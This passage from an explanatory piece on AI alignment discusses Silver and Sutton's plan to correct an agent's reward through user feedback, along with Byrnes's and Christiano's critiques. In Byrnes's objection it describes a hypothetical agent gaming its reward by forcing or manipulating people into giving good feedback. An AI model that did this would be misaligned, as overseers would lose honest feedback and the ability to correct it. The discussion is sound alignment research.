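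Silver and Sutton would address the first problem by using the user's feedback to correct the reward. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system making too many paperclips would detect people's distress and change course, though he didn't claim to have the full answer. Byrnes replies that an agent could also raise its score by forcing or manipulating people into giving good feedback, and that choosing among many reward functions doesn't help if all of them are dangerous.

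User feedback would probably fix many ordinary mistakes, since people can object to a bad fitness plan long before anything terrible happens. It is much weaker against an agent that can control the feedback, and Silver and Sutton's proposal has no specific defence against such an agent. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting to be the solution, because he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will need long-term goals. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that removing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

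Whether training starts from a pretrained model matters as much for an agent's behaviour as for its ability. Byrnes thinks the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence of real good behaviour, because pretraining leads them to imitate people, though he expects more reward training to weaken this effect. An agent trained from scratch would have no human habits to guide it when two behaviours earn the same reward, so its designers would have to specify far more.
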